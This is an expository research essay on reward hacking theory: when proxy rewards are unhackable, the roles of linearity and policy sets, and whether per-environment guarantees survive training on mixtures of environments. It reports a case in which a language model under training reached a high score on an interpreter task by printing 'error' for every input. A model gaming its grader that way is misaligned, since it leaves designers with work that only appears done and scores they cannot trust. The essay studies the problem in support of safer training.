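# Treating Many Training Environments as One Decision Problem: Do Guarantees Against Reward Hacking Carry Over?

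## Background: imperfect rewards and training on many environments

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each attempt at a task a numerical score, called the reward, and shifting the system towards behavior that scored highly. Engineers first used it mostly for robots and game-playing programs, and developers of large language models now rely on it heavily. The reward someone writes down is usually a stand-in for what they want. A small mathematical theory describes when such a stand-in is safe to maximize, but it covers one environment at a time. Current models learn from hundreds or thousands of environments at once, and it is not obvious which of the theory's results still hold in that setting.

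### A robot with three rooms

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), a starting distribution over states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment is everything in the MDP except the reward.

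*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a household robot as its first example. The robot cleans some of the rooms in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. We can model this as a three-step MDP in which the robot starts in the attic, cleans or skips it, faces the same choice in the bedroom, and ends in the kitchen.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so in this house it amounts to a list of rooms to clean, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such lists.

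The return of a policy is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over any randomness. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, and nothing for skipping a room. With a discount factor of 1, cleaning only the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 1 + 3 = 4. With a factor of 0.9, the kitchen reward is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 because it comes two steps after the start, so the return falls to 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43.

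Most of the theory works with visit counts instead of policies. For each state and action, the visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot above has a count of 1 for cleaning the attic, 0 for cleaning the bedroom and 0.81 for cleaning the kitchen. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom, the bedroom count would be 0.45. The return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count, so it is linear in the visit counts. Skalse and colleagues trace the severity of their main result to this linearity.

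The true reward is what the designer wants maximized, and the proxy reward is what the agent receives in training. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each, but the proxy leaves something out. The table gives the returns of all eight deterministic policies (discount factor 1) under the true reward and two proxies from the paper.

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy paying for attic and bedroom | Proxy paying for attic only |
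|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy ranks "attic" above "bedroom, kitchen", while the owner ranks them the other way. Such a pair is an inversion. The proxy that rewards two rooms has no inversions in the table. It misses some distinctions (it gives "attic, kitchen" no more than "attic"), but switching to a policy with higher proxy return never lowers true return. The paper calls such a proxy unhackable, here with respect to these eight policies in this house.

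A proxy can be imperfect because it leaves out a room or because it rounds the rooms' values. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. This proxy is still unhackable among the eight policies. But if the kitchen's true worth rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more (3) than cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5), while the proxy gives a higher reward for the two rooms. The same proxy can therefore be unhackable in one house and hackable in another. Whether it is unhackable always depends on the environment, the true reward and the set of policies.

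### Reward hacking in practice

Reward hacking occurs when training on a proxy reward finds behaviour that scores well but serves the designer badly. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case from the training of a 120-billion-parameter language model. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest score.

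Of 225 recorded sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score. Any real interpreter that scored lower ranked below a program that interpreted nothing. This is the same problem as with the attic-only robot, on a larger scale.

### From one environment to a mixture

To train a policy on many environments, the trainer repeatedly draws one at random, runs the policy in it for one episode (a single run from start to finish), and adjusts the policy based on the reward. The environment stays the same throughout the episode. The set of environments, together with the probability of drawing each, is called a mixture.

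Write J₁(π) for the return of a policy π in the first environment, J₂(π) for its return in the second, and so on, and let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities. The return in the mixture is the weighted average

J(π) = p₁J₁(π) + p₂J₂(π) + … + pₙJₙ(π).

There are two such averages, one of true returns and one of proxy returns. Training increases the proxy average, but the designer cares about the true one.

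Suppose the robot may work in either of two houses, and is in the first with probability 0.75. The attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 in the first house, and 1, 1.5 and 3 in the second. If the robot cleans the attic and bedroom in the first house and only the kitchen in the second, its true return is 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.625. Its return under the proxy, which values every room at 1, is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75.

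That plan assumes the robot can tell the houses apart. The context is the label identifying which environment came up. It is visible if the policy observes it and hidden otherwise. The robot has 8 × 8 = 64 deterministic plans if it can read the address, but only the original 8 if it can't and gets no other clue along the way. Any formal model of a mixture has to specify whether the context is visible, because that determines which policies there are to compare. Language models fall somewhere in between, since the prompt and the available tools often reveal the environment but aren't guaranteed to.

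### What current models train on

For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, including the output of any tools, and an action is the next piece of text. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a set-up in which the model gets a task and a set of possible actions, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader, which corresponds to the proxy reward in the robot example, may be a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as it should) or another language model with a marking scheme.

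Avalon-M1 is a useful example because its documentation is unusually detailed. Zarov and colleagues trained the model on 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks, of which the run used 30,509. Software accounts for 48 of the environments, science and education for 22, and financial services for 21. The rest cover health care, media, games, professional services and industry. The trainer first draws an environment, then a task within it. Science and education hold about 85% of the tasks but only 15% of the environments, so they would have had most of the weight in training if the trainer had drawn tasks directly.

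Other developers count environments differently. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 1,827 synthetic environments containing 4,417 tasks, each with its own checking program, alongside 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks and 5,908 tasks solved by running code in a notebook. A single environment may therefore contain thousands of tasks by one laboratory's count and only two or three by another's. This difference matters little for the mathematics, because a bundle of tasks can be treated either as one environment whose starting distribution picks the task or as a small mixture of environments.

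The graders vary as much as the tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes four kinds. Tests grade the coding tasks, while code and a language model together mark office work against checklists. When the model has to copy a visual design, its score comes mainly from measures such as pixel-by-pixel similarity. In the security tasks, it must trigger a crash of the right type at the right place in a program. Each grader is a different way to approximate success with a number, and each can go wrong in its own way. Their scores can also be on different scales. In Avalon-M1, the top scores on one graphics task were between 0.71 and 0.76, while a cheating solution to a compiler task scored 1,247.

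*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes training one model in a single reinforcement learning stage that spans all available environments, from terminal use and mathematics to safety and chat. According to the report, as the number of environments grows, each domain supplies only a small share of any training batch, which weakens its training signal. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models afterwards and taught their skills to the general model, so training can include more than the mixture of environments.

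The weighted average is an idealization in two further ways. First, the weights change during training, because Avalon-M1's trainer favours environments where scores are changing fastest and some environments joined the run late. A mixture with fixed probabilities therefore describes a moment of training better than a whole run. Second, the update rule uses relative rather than raw returns. The objective in *MiMo-V2.6* is an expectation over prompts from the union of all the task datasets, but the quantity it averages depends on how each attempt compares with other attempts at the same prompt. This probably evens out much of the difference in units, but a single policy is still trained on a pooled score.

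### Separate audits and a pooled objective

Developers know that graders can be exploited. According to Epoch AI, the people it interviewed about building environments consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key sign of quality. Developers work on this robustness one environment at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For each coding environment, several agents attempt the task, and a separate agent then looks for flaws, including "hackability risks". If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task is checked again. The task joins the unified training system only after it passes. Xiaomi's team ran a dedicated "hack agent" on its coding environments and kept patching them until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any of them. During the Avalon-M1 run, Zarov and colleagues merged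 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They audited the entire collection every one to three days, but every reward hack they describe exploits a single environment.

None of this work addresses trade-offs between environments. The average score across environments can rise even when the score in one of them falls. With 147 equally likely environments, a one-point loss in one is offset in the average if each of the other 146 gains 0.007. If the gains are in proxy reward and the loss is in something the designer wanted, the pooled score rises and the inspection reports still show no problems.

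Trade-offs between environments disappear at the optimum if the policy can see the context and behave independently in each environment, because the best policy for the sum is then also the best for every environment. But training does not start at the optimum and may never reach it. Skalse and colleagues designed their definition of hackability with this in mind. It makes no assumption about the path optimization takes, and it covers any change in policy that improves the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In a model with one set of weights, a change that helps with spreadsheets may hurt with proofs, so the intermediate policies are the ones that matter.

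An audit is a search for exploits, and it can miss some. A certificate is stronger. It is a proof that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable in a stated environment and among stated policies. No practical audit comes close to that standard, so certificates make a useful test case. If proofs for each environment don't protect the mixture, clean audits of each environment can't protect it either.

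The first of three questions is whether the definitions still make sense for a mixture of environments. Defining an inversion requires a set of policies to compare, and for a mixture that set depends on what the policy can observe. It also requires a true reward for the whole mixture, which means deciding how much, say, a repaired bug counts relative to a well-made slide deck. Few developers will ever have written that down.

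A further question is whether certificates for the individual environments give a certificate for the combined problem. This is the direction that matters to someone who builds environments one at a time and wants to add each new one without re-examining the others.

A further question is whether a guarantee for all the environments together also gives a guarantee for each one. A guarantee about the average over 147 environments is of limited use to a user who works in only one of them if good behaviour elsewhere can offset an inversion there.

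## What it means for a proxy reward to be unhackable

Skalse and colleagues define hackability for one environment and one set Π of policies. Write J(π) for the true return of a policy π and J̃(π) for its proxy return. The two rewards are hackable, relative to that environment and that set, if Π contains policies π and π′ with

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

If moving from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, the pair is an inversion. The rewards are unhackable if the policy set Π contains no inversion.

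Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in either return does not count as hacking. In the house with three equally valuable rooms, the true reward is [1, 1, 1] for attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the proxy that ignores the kitchen is [1, 1, 0]. If a robot stops cleaning the kitchen, its true return falls by 1 but its proxy return stays the same, which the definition allows.

We could confirm that [1, 1, 0] is unhackable by comparing all 28 pairs of the eight deterministic policies, but there is a shorter way. All returns here are whole numbers, so if the proxy return rises, it rises by at least 1. The true return equals the proxy return, plus 1 if the robot cleans the kitchen, so a change in whether it cleans the kitchen can lower the true return by at most 1. The true return therefore can't fall when the proxy return rises. With the attic-only proxy, [1, 0, 0], it can, because the two rooms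 that proxy leaves out together add more to the true return than the attic does.

The environment matters as much as the rewards. Suppose the robot visits the rooms in order with a discount factor of 0.9. Cleaning only the attic now has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. That is an inversion, so [1, 1, 0] has become hackable among the same eight policies, although neither reward has changed. (This case is a derivation from the definition. Skalse and colleagues add up the rooms without discounting.)

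The definition is symmetric because swapping the labels "true" and "proxy" does not change the inversions. This looks odd, since a designer cares only about the true reward. Even if we consider only sequences of policies along which the proxy return keeps rising, we get the same definition, because the step from π to π′ is already such a sequence.

Two rewards are unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in Π alike, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that all policies in Π have the same return under it. In either case, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. A constant reward is therefore unhackable with respect to every true reward, but training on it gives the robot no direction. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a pair can be unhackable without meeting either condition. Over the eight deterministic policies, [1, 1, 0] is unhackable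 with respect to the true reward and meets neither condition.

### What changes when the robot can toss coins

The middle ground disappears on larger policy sets. The argument is shortest for history-dependent policies, which can use everything seen so far in the episode. Suppose two nontrivial rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies.

If a proxy reward is unhackable, some policy must be best under both the proxy and the true reward. Otherwise, take a policy that is best under the true reward and another that is best under the proxy. Each scores strictly higher than the other under the reward it maximizes, and unhackability rules out such an inversion. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both.

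Now suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode, then follows the best policy throughout with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. (A history-dependent policy can reproduce this mixture without storing the result of the toss, because its past actions show how likely each result was.) As λ goes from 0 to 1, the return rises linearly from the minimum to the maximum under either reward. Any policy π therefore has the same true return as the coin-tossing policy at some value of λ, called α, and the same proxy return at some value β. If α and β differ, setting λ halfway between them gives the coin-tossing policy a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other. This can't happen if the proxy is unhackable, so α must equal β for every policy.

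In the robot example, this shows that the proxy [1, 1, 0] is hackable. Cleaning everything is best under both rewards, and cleaning nothing is worst. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 out of a possible 3, so α is 1/3, but its proxy return is 0, so β is 0. The midpoint of α and β is 1/6. A robot that cleans the whole house one time in six, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of about 0.33. Its proxy return is higher than the kitchen-only robot's, even though its true return is lower.

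If α equals β for every policy, each policy is at the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards. The proxy return is then the true return times a positive number, plus a constant. Skalse and colleagues conclude only that the two rewards are equivalent, but this stronger result follows directly from their argument.

### Theorem 1 and the role of linearity

Memoryless policies act on the current observation alone, so to randomize they have to toss a coin at every step instead of tossing once and sticking with the result. This can lead to very different behavior. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a room, and after each step either stays or leaves for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, always staying has a return of 10 and leaving after the first step has a return of 1. Choosing between them with a single fair toss at the start gives an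 expected return of 5.5, but a new fair toss after every step gives only about 1.8.

So the return is not linear in a memoryless policy's action probabilities. It is still linear in the visit counts, which is enough for Skalse and colleagues to prove their main result, Theorem 1. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all memoryless policies contains an open set, so a proxy with no inversions there is either trivial or has the same ranking as the true reward. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing special about the transition probabilities.

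The proof by Skalse and colleagues represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. They first show that an open set of policies fills a solid region of the space that visit counts can occupy. Because returns are linear in these counts, the points with equal true return form flat, parallel sheets inside this region, and so do the points with equal proxy return. If a sheet of equal true return crosses one of equal proxy return, some points near the crossing lie above one and below the other, which gives an inversion. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same sheets. Since the sheets are flat and parallel, agreement in one small region extends to every policy in the set. Policies that tie under one reward also tie under the other, and without inversions the rest of the ranking must also match.

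In the undiscounted house, the region is a cube whose coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room. A robot that cleans each room with probability 0.5 has a true return of 1.5 and a proxy return of 1 under [1, 1, 0]. Lowering the attic's probability to 0.4 and raising the kitchen's to 0.7 increases the true return to 1.6 but reduces the proxy return to 0.9. Even a small change in the robot's behavior can therefore move the two returns in opposite directions.

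Skalse and colleagues show that two ways of excluding policies that training is unlikely to produce do not help. One keeps only policies whose return is within some small ε of the best, and the other keeps only those that choose one action in each state with probability at least δ, for some δ below 1. Both sets still contain an open set. Slightly changing the action probabilities of a policy in either set usually leaves it in that set.

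The remaining inversions can also be large. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen. Its proxy return is 2, the highest possible, and its true return is also 2. Another robot always cleans the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic 95% of the time, so its proxy return is 1.95 and its true return is 2.95. Both robots are within 0.05 of the best proxy return and at least 95% deterministic in every room. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the proxy return by 0.05 but lowers the true return by 0.95.

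### Finite policy sets and a correction

[1, 1, 0] can be unhackable among the eight deterministic policies because they contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers finite policy sets like this one. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) found and closed a gap in the theorem's original version. Under the corrected version, if a policy set is finite and its visit counts do not all lie on one line, then every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

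The proof gradually turns the true reward into its own negative, which reverses every strict ranking of policies. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. At the first new tie, there are no inversions yet, but the new reward is no longer equivalent to the original. In the house example, suppose the reward starts at [1, 1, 1] and the kitchen's reward is gradually lowered. No strict ranking changes until the kitchen's reward reaches 0, which gives the proxy [1, 1, 0], and cleaning the kitchen no longer affects the return. Below 0, the robot earns more by skipping the kitchen, so inversions appear.

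The argument fails if all the policies tie at the same moment, because the reward at that point is trivial. Skalse and colleagues had assumed that two policies with different visit counts were enough to avoid this. Suppose a robot can clean only the attic, and does so never, half the time or always. Its visit counts lie on one line, so a reward ranks the three policies only by the value it assigns to cleaning the attic. If that value is positive, the ranking matches the owner's. If it is negative, the ranking is reversed, and if it is zero, all three policies tie. None of these gives an interesting proxy. The same problem arises with any two policies, because two points always lie on a line, so the original theorem failed in the smallest case it was meant to cover.

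With three policies that don't all lie on one line, the path from the true reward to its negative can go around the trivial rewards instead of having to pass through them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard the omission as a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact. This seems right, since most policy sets of interest meet the extra condition.

Theorem 2 guarantees only that a proxy exists. That proxy may differ from the true reward by a single tie, which is not much of a simplification. Designers also can't freely choose which policies to tie. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that ties three of the four deterministic policies ties the fourth as well. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, they give one example that allows interesting unhackable pairs and one that does not.

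### A more general theorem about inversions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues studied a related problem in systems that plan with a world model, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. The reward may be perfect, but the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. For a given reward and policy set, they call two sets of transition probabilities exploitable if there are two policies such that one has the higher return under the first set of probabilities and the other has the higher return under the second. A system that improves its plan inside the model can then perform worse in the real environment.

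The flat-sheet argument doesn't work when transition probabilities differ, because the same policy then has different visit counts in each environment and there is no common space in which to compare the sheets. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead use value functions, which assign to each policy its return for a particular reward in a particular environment. They proved that if two value functions are non-trivial and not equivalent, any policy set that contains an open set contains an inversion between them. Theorem 1 is the special case in which only the reward differs. Their result also covers differences in transition probabilities, so it is a natural tool for comparing the environments in a mixture.

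The proof relies on the return being a rational function of the action probabilities, or a ratio of two polynomials. For example, if the agent that can stay or leave stays with probability θ after each step, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9θ). More generally, the return from any state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them together produces a ratio of polynomials.

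If a small change to a policy raises one value function and lowers the other, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that form an inversion. If no policy in the open set allows such a change, the two functions increase in the same directions throughout the set. For arbitrary functions, this agreement could fail outside the set. But a rational function is determined by its values on an open set, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to extend the agreement to all memoryless policies, which makes the value functions equivalent.

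Theorem 2 has no counterpart for transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe an environment with two states, equally likely at the start, in which one action in each state earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. They consider three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes it in only one of the states. These policies rank the same under any transition probabilities, so any two sets of transition probabilities are equivalent and an interesting unexploitable pair can't exist. Rewards leave more freedom because they can be any numbers, while probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1.

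### Adding policies can only create inversions

An inversion is a pair of policies, so adding policies to the set doesn't remove it. Enlarging the set can therefore make an unhackable proxy hackable, but it can't make a hackable proxy unhackable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues start from a very large policy set because if exploitation were avoidable there, it would be avoidable on every subset.

The table applies this to the undiscounted house, with a true reward of [1, 1, 1].

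| Policies available to the robot | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| clean nothing; attic; attic and bedroom | unhackable | unhackable |
| all eight deterministic policies | unhackable | hackable |
| all memoryless policies, including random ones | hackable | hackable |

With only three policies, even the attic-only proxy is unhackable, because the robot cannot clean the kitchen or choose the bedroom over the attic. A claim of unhackability is therefore stronger when it covers a larger set of policies.

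Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, prove a guarantee for the smallest useful set of policies. Their method trains a policy on a proxy, collects preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy, corrects the proxy and repeats. Under several assumptions, including preferences without noise, the corrected proxy is unhackable on the set containing just the trained policy and the reference once the trained policy stops changing. In effect, the trained policy is then no worse than the reference under the true reward.

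The guarantee doesn't cover policies that further training might reach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the corrected rewards for longer than they had trained during the correction. Performance held up in simulations of traffic and a pandemic but deteriorated in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes. Because the experiments don't meet all the theorem's assumptions, this result illustrates the limit but doesn't test it.

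### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. An inversion counts even if one of its policies has a low proxy return and is too complex for training ever to find. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would have a high true return and a low proxy return. This is enough to make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. Simple behaviors with a high true return and a low proxy return are more worrying, because training may find them early. A developer could then come to trust the proxy before further optimization drives the true return down.

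A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with hand-made proxies in nine settings, five of which led to reward hacking. Almost any imperfect proxy is hackable when policies can randomize, so knowing whether each proxy was hackable probably wouldn't have distinguished those five settings from the other four. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore inversions that lose little true reward, or weight inversions by how likely training is to encounter them.

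They defend the strict version as a starting point because nobody can predict which policies training will visit. Reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from optimal, and better optimization can change behavior abruptly. In one simulated running task they cite, improved training produced a cartwheeling motion, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. In other experiments, the true return rose along with the proxy at first, then collapsed.

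A different objection is that an unhackable proxy can still allow harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theoretical work on misspecified objectives typically fails to separate suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose measuring performance against a baseline, the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. The definition of hackability has no such baseline, because it only compares policies with each other. The robot that skips the kitchen is one of the two policies in an inversion, yet it leaves the house cleaner than having no robot would. Suppose that every policy also breaks a vase worth 10 points to the owner. Among the eight deterministic policies, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is still unhackable, but all eight leave the owner worse off than with no robot.

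## Ways to write many environments as one decision problem

To apply the definition of hackability to a mixture, we must first write the mixture as a single decision problem. Researchers have several formal models for this, and they developed most of them to study how policies adapt to new tasks. The models differ mainly in what the policy observes.

Suppose a robot starts in the hall of one of two houses, each with probability 0.5. It can sweep the hall, which earns 2 and ends the episode, or push the kitchen door. If the door opens, the robot cleans the kitchen, which earns 3 and ends the episode. Otherwise it stays in the hall and chooses again. The kitchen door is stiff in the first house, where it opens with probability 0.8 on each push, and locked in the second, where it never opens. The discount factor is 0.9.

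In the first house, the robot should keep pushing. The return V from doing so satisfies V = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 2.93, while sweeping earns only 2. In the second house it should sweep, because pushing earns nothing. How well it can do in the mixture depends on whether it can tell the houses apart. (All returns for this example are derivations.)

### When the context is visible

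*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual MDP as a tuple (C, S, A, M). C is the set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all environments share, and M assigns an MDP to each context, with its own transition probabilities, reward and starting distribution. In the example, the contexts are the two houses, the states are "in the hall" and "finished", and the actions are "sweep" and "push".

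This tuple contains no probabilities for the contexts, which may come up at random or be chosen by an adversary. A mixture also needs a probability p(c) for each context c. *NASimJax* (2026), a framework for training policies that probe the security of computer networks, includes p(c) in its tuple and uses the average return over contexts as its objective. Without probabilities, a designer can still maximize the worst-case return, which Hallak and colleagues suggest when episodes are too short to identify the context. In the example, this means sweeping at once, which guarantees a return of 2, because every push lowers the return in the locked house.

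If the policy sees the context, the mixture is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (c, s) of a context and a state. The starting distribution picks the context, and no action ever changes it:

P((c, s′) | (c, s), a) = Pᶜ(s′ | s, a)

R((c, s), a) = Rᶜ(s, a)

Here Pᶜ and Rᶜ are the transition probabilities and reward for context c. Each context occurs with probability p(c) and lasts for the whole episode, so the return in this MDP is the weighted average J(π) of the returns in the environments. Likewise, the visit count for an action in the pair (c, s) is p(c) times its count in environment c alone. The example has 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. The best policy pushes in the first house and sweeps in the second, for a return of 0.5 × 2.93 + 0.5 × 2 ≈ 2.46.

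An ordinary MDP has only one discount factor, but the environments in a mixture may have different ones. To combine them, we can use the largest factor everywhere and give environments with smaller factors a chance of ending after each step. For example, a factor of 0.81 is equivalent to a factor of 0.9 with a 10% chance that the episode ends after each step, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Hallak and colleagues preferred to keep a separate, smaller table of transition probabilities for each context rather than put the context into the state. State-context pairs fall into separate groups with no transitions between them, so one large table is mostly zeros and doesn't help a learner generalize. This is a good reason to choose a different representation for learning, but it doesn't affect the returns, so the pairs are still convenient for reasoning about guarantees.

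The name "contextual MDP" is used for both visible and hidden contexts. Hallak and colleagues treat a visible context as the simplest case but focus on hidden contexts, such as the age or gender of a website's visitor, which the site has to infer from the pages the visitor opens. Later authors often use the term when the policy sees the context, so readers can't tell from the name alone which policies are available.

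### When a hidden parameter sets the dynamics

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) models tasks whose dynamics depend on a few unknown numbers, such as the exact weight and length of an unfamiliar baseball bat, which determine how it swings. The model is a tuple (S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ), where Θ is the set of possible parameter values and P_Θ is a probability distribution over them. Each task starts with a draw of θ from P_Θ, and θ stays fixed until the task ends. The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a, θ) depend on θ, but the reward R is the same in every task. In the two houses, θ is the probability that a push opens the door, so it is either 0.8 or 0.

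Other versions also let the hidden context change the reward. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, allow both kinds of influence. For example, wind can affect a robot's movement, and a changing target object can affect its reward. Their context can also change during an episode, whereas in a mixture it stays fixed. They prove that four consecutive observations are enough, in principle, to recover the hidden context up to a relabelling. The proof assumes, among other things, that different contexts affect the data differently. This assumption fails for a robot that always sweeps the hall, because sweeping has the same result in both houses.

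A hidden parameter turns the problem into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the policy receives an observation instead of the full state. Here the full state is (θ, s) and the observation is s. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris note that their model is simpler than a general POMDP because the parameter never changes during a task, and if the parameter were observed, the task would be an ordinary MDP.

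Suppose the robot has no memory. It sees only that it is in the hall, so it has to use the same rule in both houses and after any number of failed pushes. Its average return is 2 if it always sweeps and 0.5 × 2.93 ≈ 1.46 if it always pushes. It does better than both by pushing with probability 0.6 and sweeping otherwise, which returns about 2.51 in the first house and 1.74 in the second, for an average of 2.13. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic memoryless policy that is at least as good as any other policy, but this is not guaranteed when the context is hidden.

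Replacing the two houses with one average house, in which every push opens the door with probability 0.4, gives the wrong answer. In the average house, pushing until the door opens has a return of 2.61, which is more than the robot could get in the real mixture even if it knew the address. The plan's real return is 1.46, because a door that has failed to open once will probably fail again.

Hidden parameters don't always affect what the policy should do. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on a cart balancing a pole, with poles of different masses and lengths. Moving the cart in the direction the pole is falling is the best rule for all of them. The parameters matter only for predicting the motion exactly, and even then modeling them helped little overall. The mean squared error was 0.00026, compared with 0.00027 for a model that pooled data from all the earlier poles and ignored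 their differences.

### When the policy can infer the environment

A robot with memory can treat each failed push as evidence. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for the first house. A push fails there with probability 0.2 and always fails in the second house, so Bayes' rule gives

P(first house | one failed push) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

This updated probability is called the posterior, or the robot's belief. A second failure lowers it to 1/26 and a third to 1/126.

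Meta-reinforcement learning trains policies of this kind on many tasks so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that practices in many kitchens. In a new kitchen, it should open the cupboards to find the pots and spices, then remember where they are.

The usual formal model is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write it as a tuple (S̄, A, R̄, T̄, T̄₀, γ). Each state in S̄ is a pair (s, h), where s is the current state of the environment and h is the history, meaning everything the policy has seen so far. The reward is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

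R̄((s, h), a) = Σ p(M | h) Rᴹ(s, a), with the sum running over the possible MDPs M.

The transition probabilities T̄ are posterior averages too, and each step adds the latest observation to the history. T̄₀ is the starting distribution.

In the example, the first push has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2. After one failure, the expected reward of another push is only 1/6 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.4. We can use these numbers to find the best plan:

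- Sweeping immediately has a return of 2.
- Pushing once and then sweeping if the door stays shut has a return of 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.28.
- After one failure, sweeping has a return of 2, while pushing again and then sweeping has a return of about 0.4 + 0.87 × 0.9 × 2 ≈ 1.96.

The robot should therefore push once, then sweep if that fails. The first push earns less on average than sweeping would, but it is worth trying because the robot can still sweep afterward. Further failures would only make another push less attractive.

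The return of 2.28 is about 0.18 lower than it would be if the robot could read the address. This shortfall remains in every episode, however long the robot trains. Hallak and colleagues make the same point about regret, the total shortfall compared with an agent that always knows the context. Some loss is unavoidable in each episode until the policy identifies the context, so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

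Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on how much later rewards count. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where it can eat for a guaranteed reward of 21. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of having better food, but going to look reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the caterpillar should look, because it can stay at the bush if the food is better and otherwise return to the weed permanently. If the discount factor is low, it should stay on the weed. A policy that is optimal for the mixture may therefore never find the best behavior for the environment it is in.

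*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) compares this kind of exploration with posterior sampling, a simpler method that picks one possible environment at random according to the belief and acts as if it were the true one. In the comparison, an agent has to find a hidden goal in a small grid. The optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from its second episode it does as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. Posterior sampling goes straight to one guessed square after another and needs six episodes to do as well.

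This comparison keeps the same goal for several episodes. Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) call such a series a meta-episode in *MAMBA*. The environment changes only when the series ends, so we have to count the whole series as one episode to fit the definition of a mixture.

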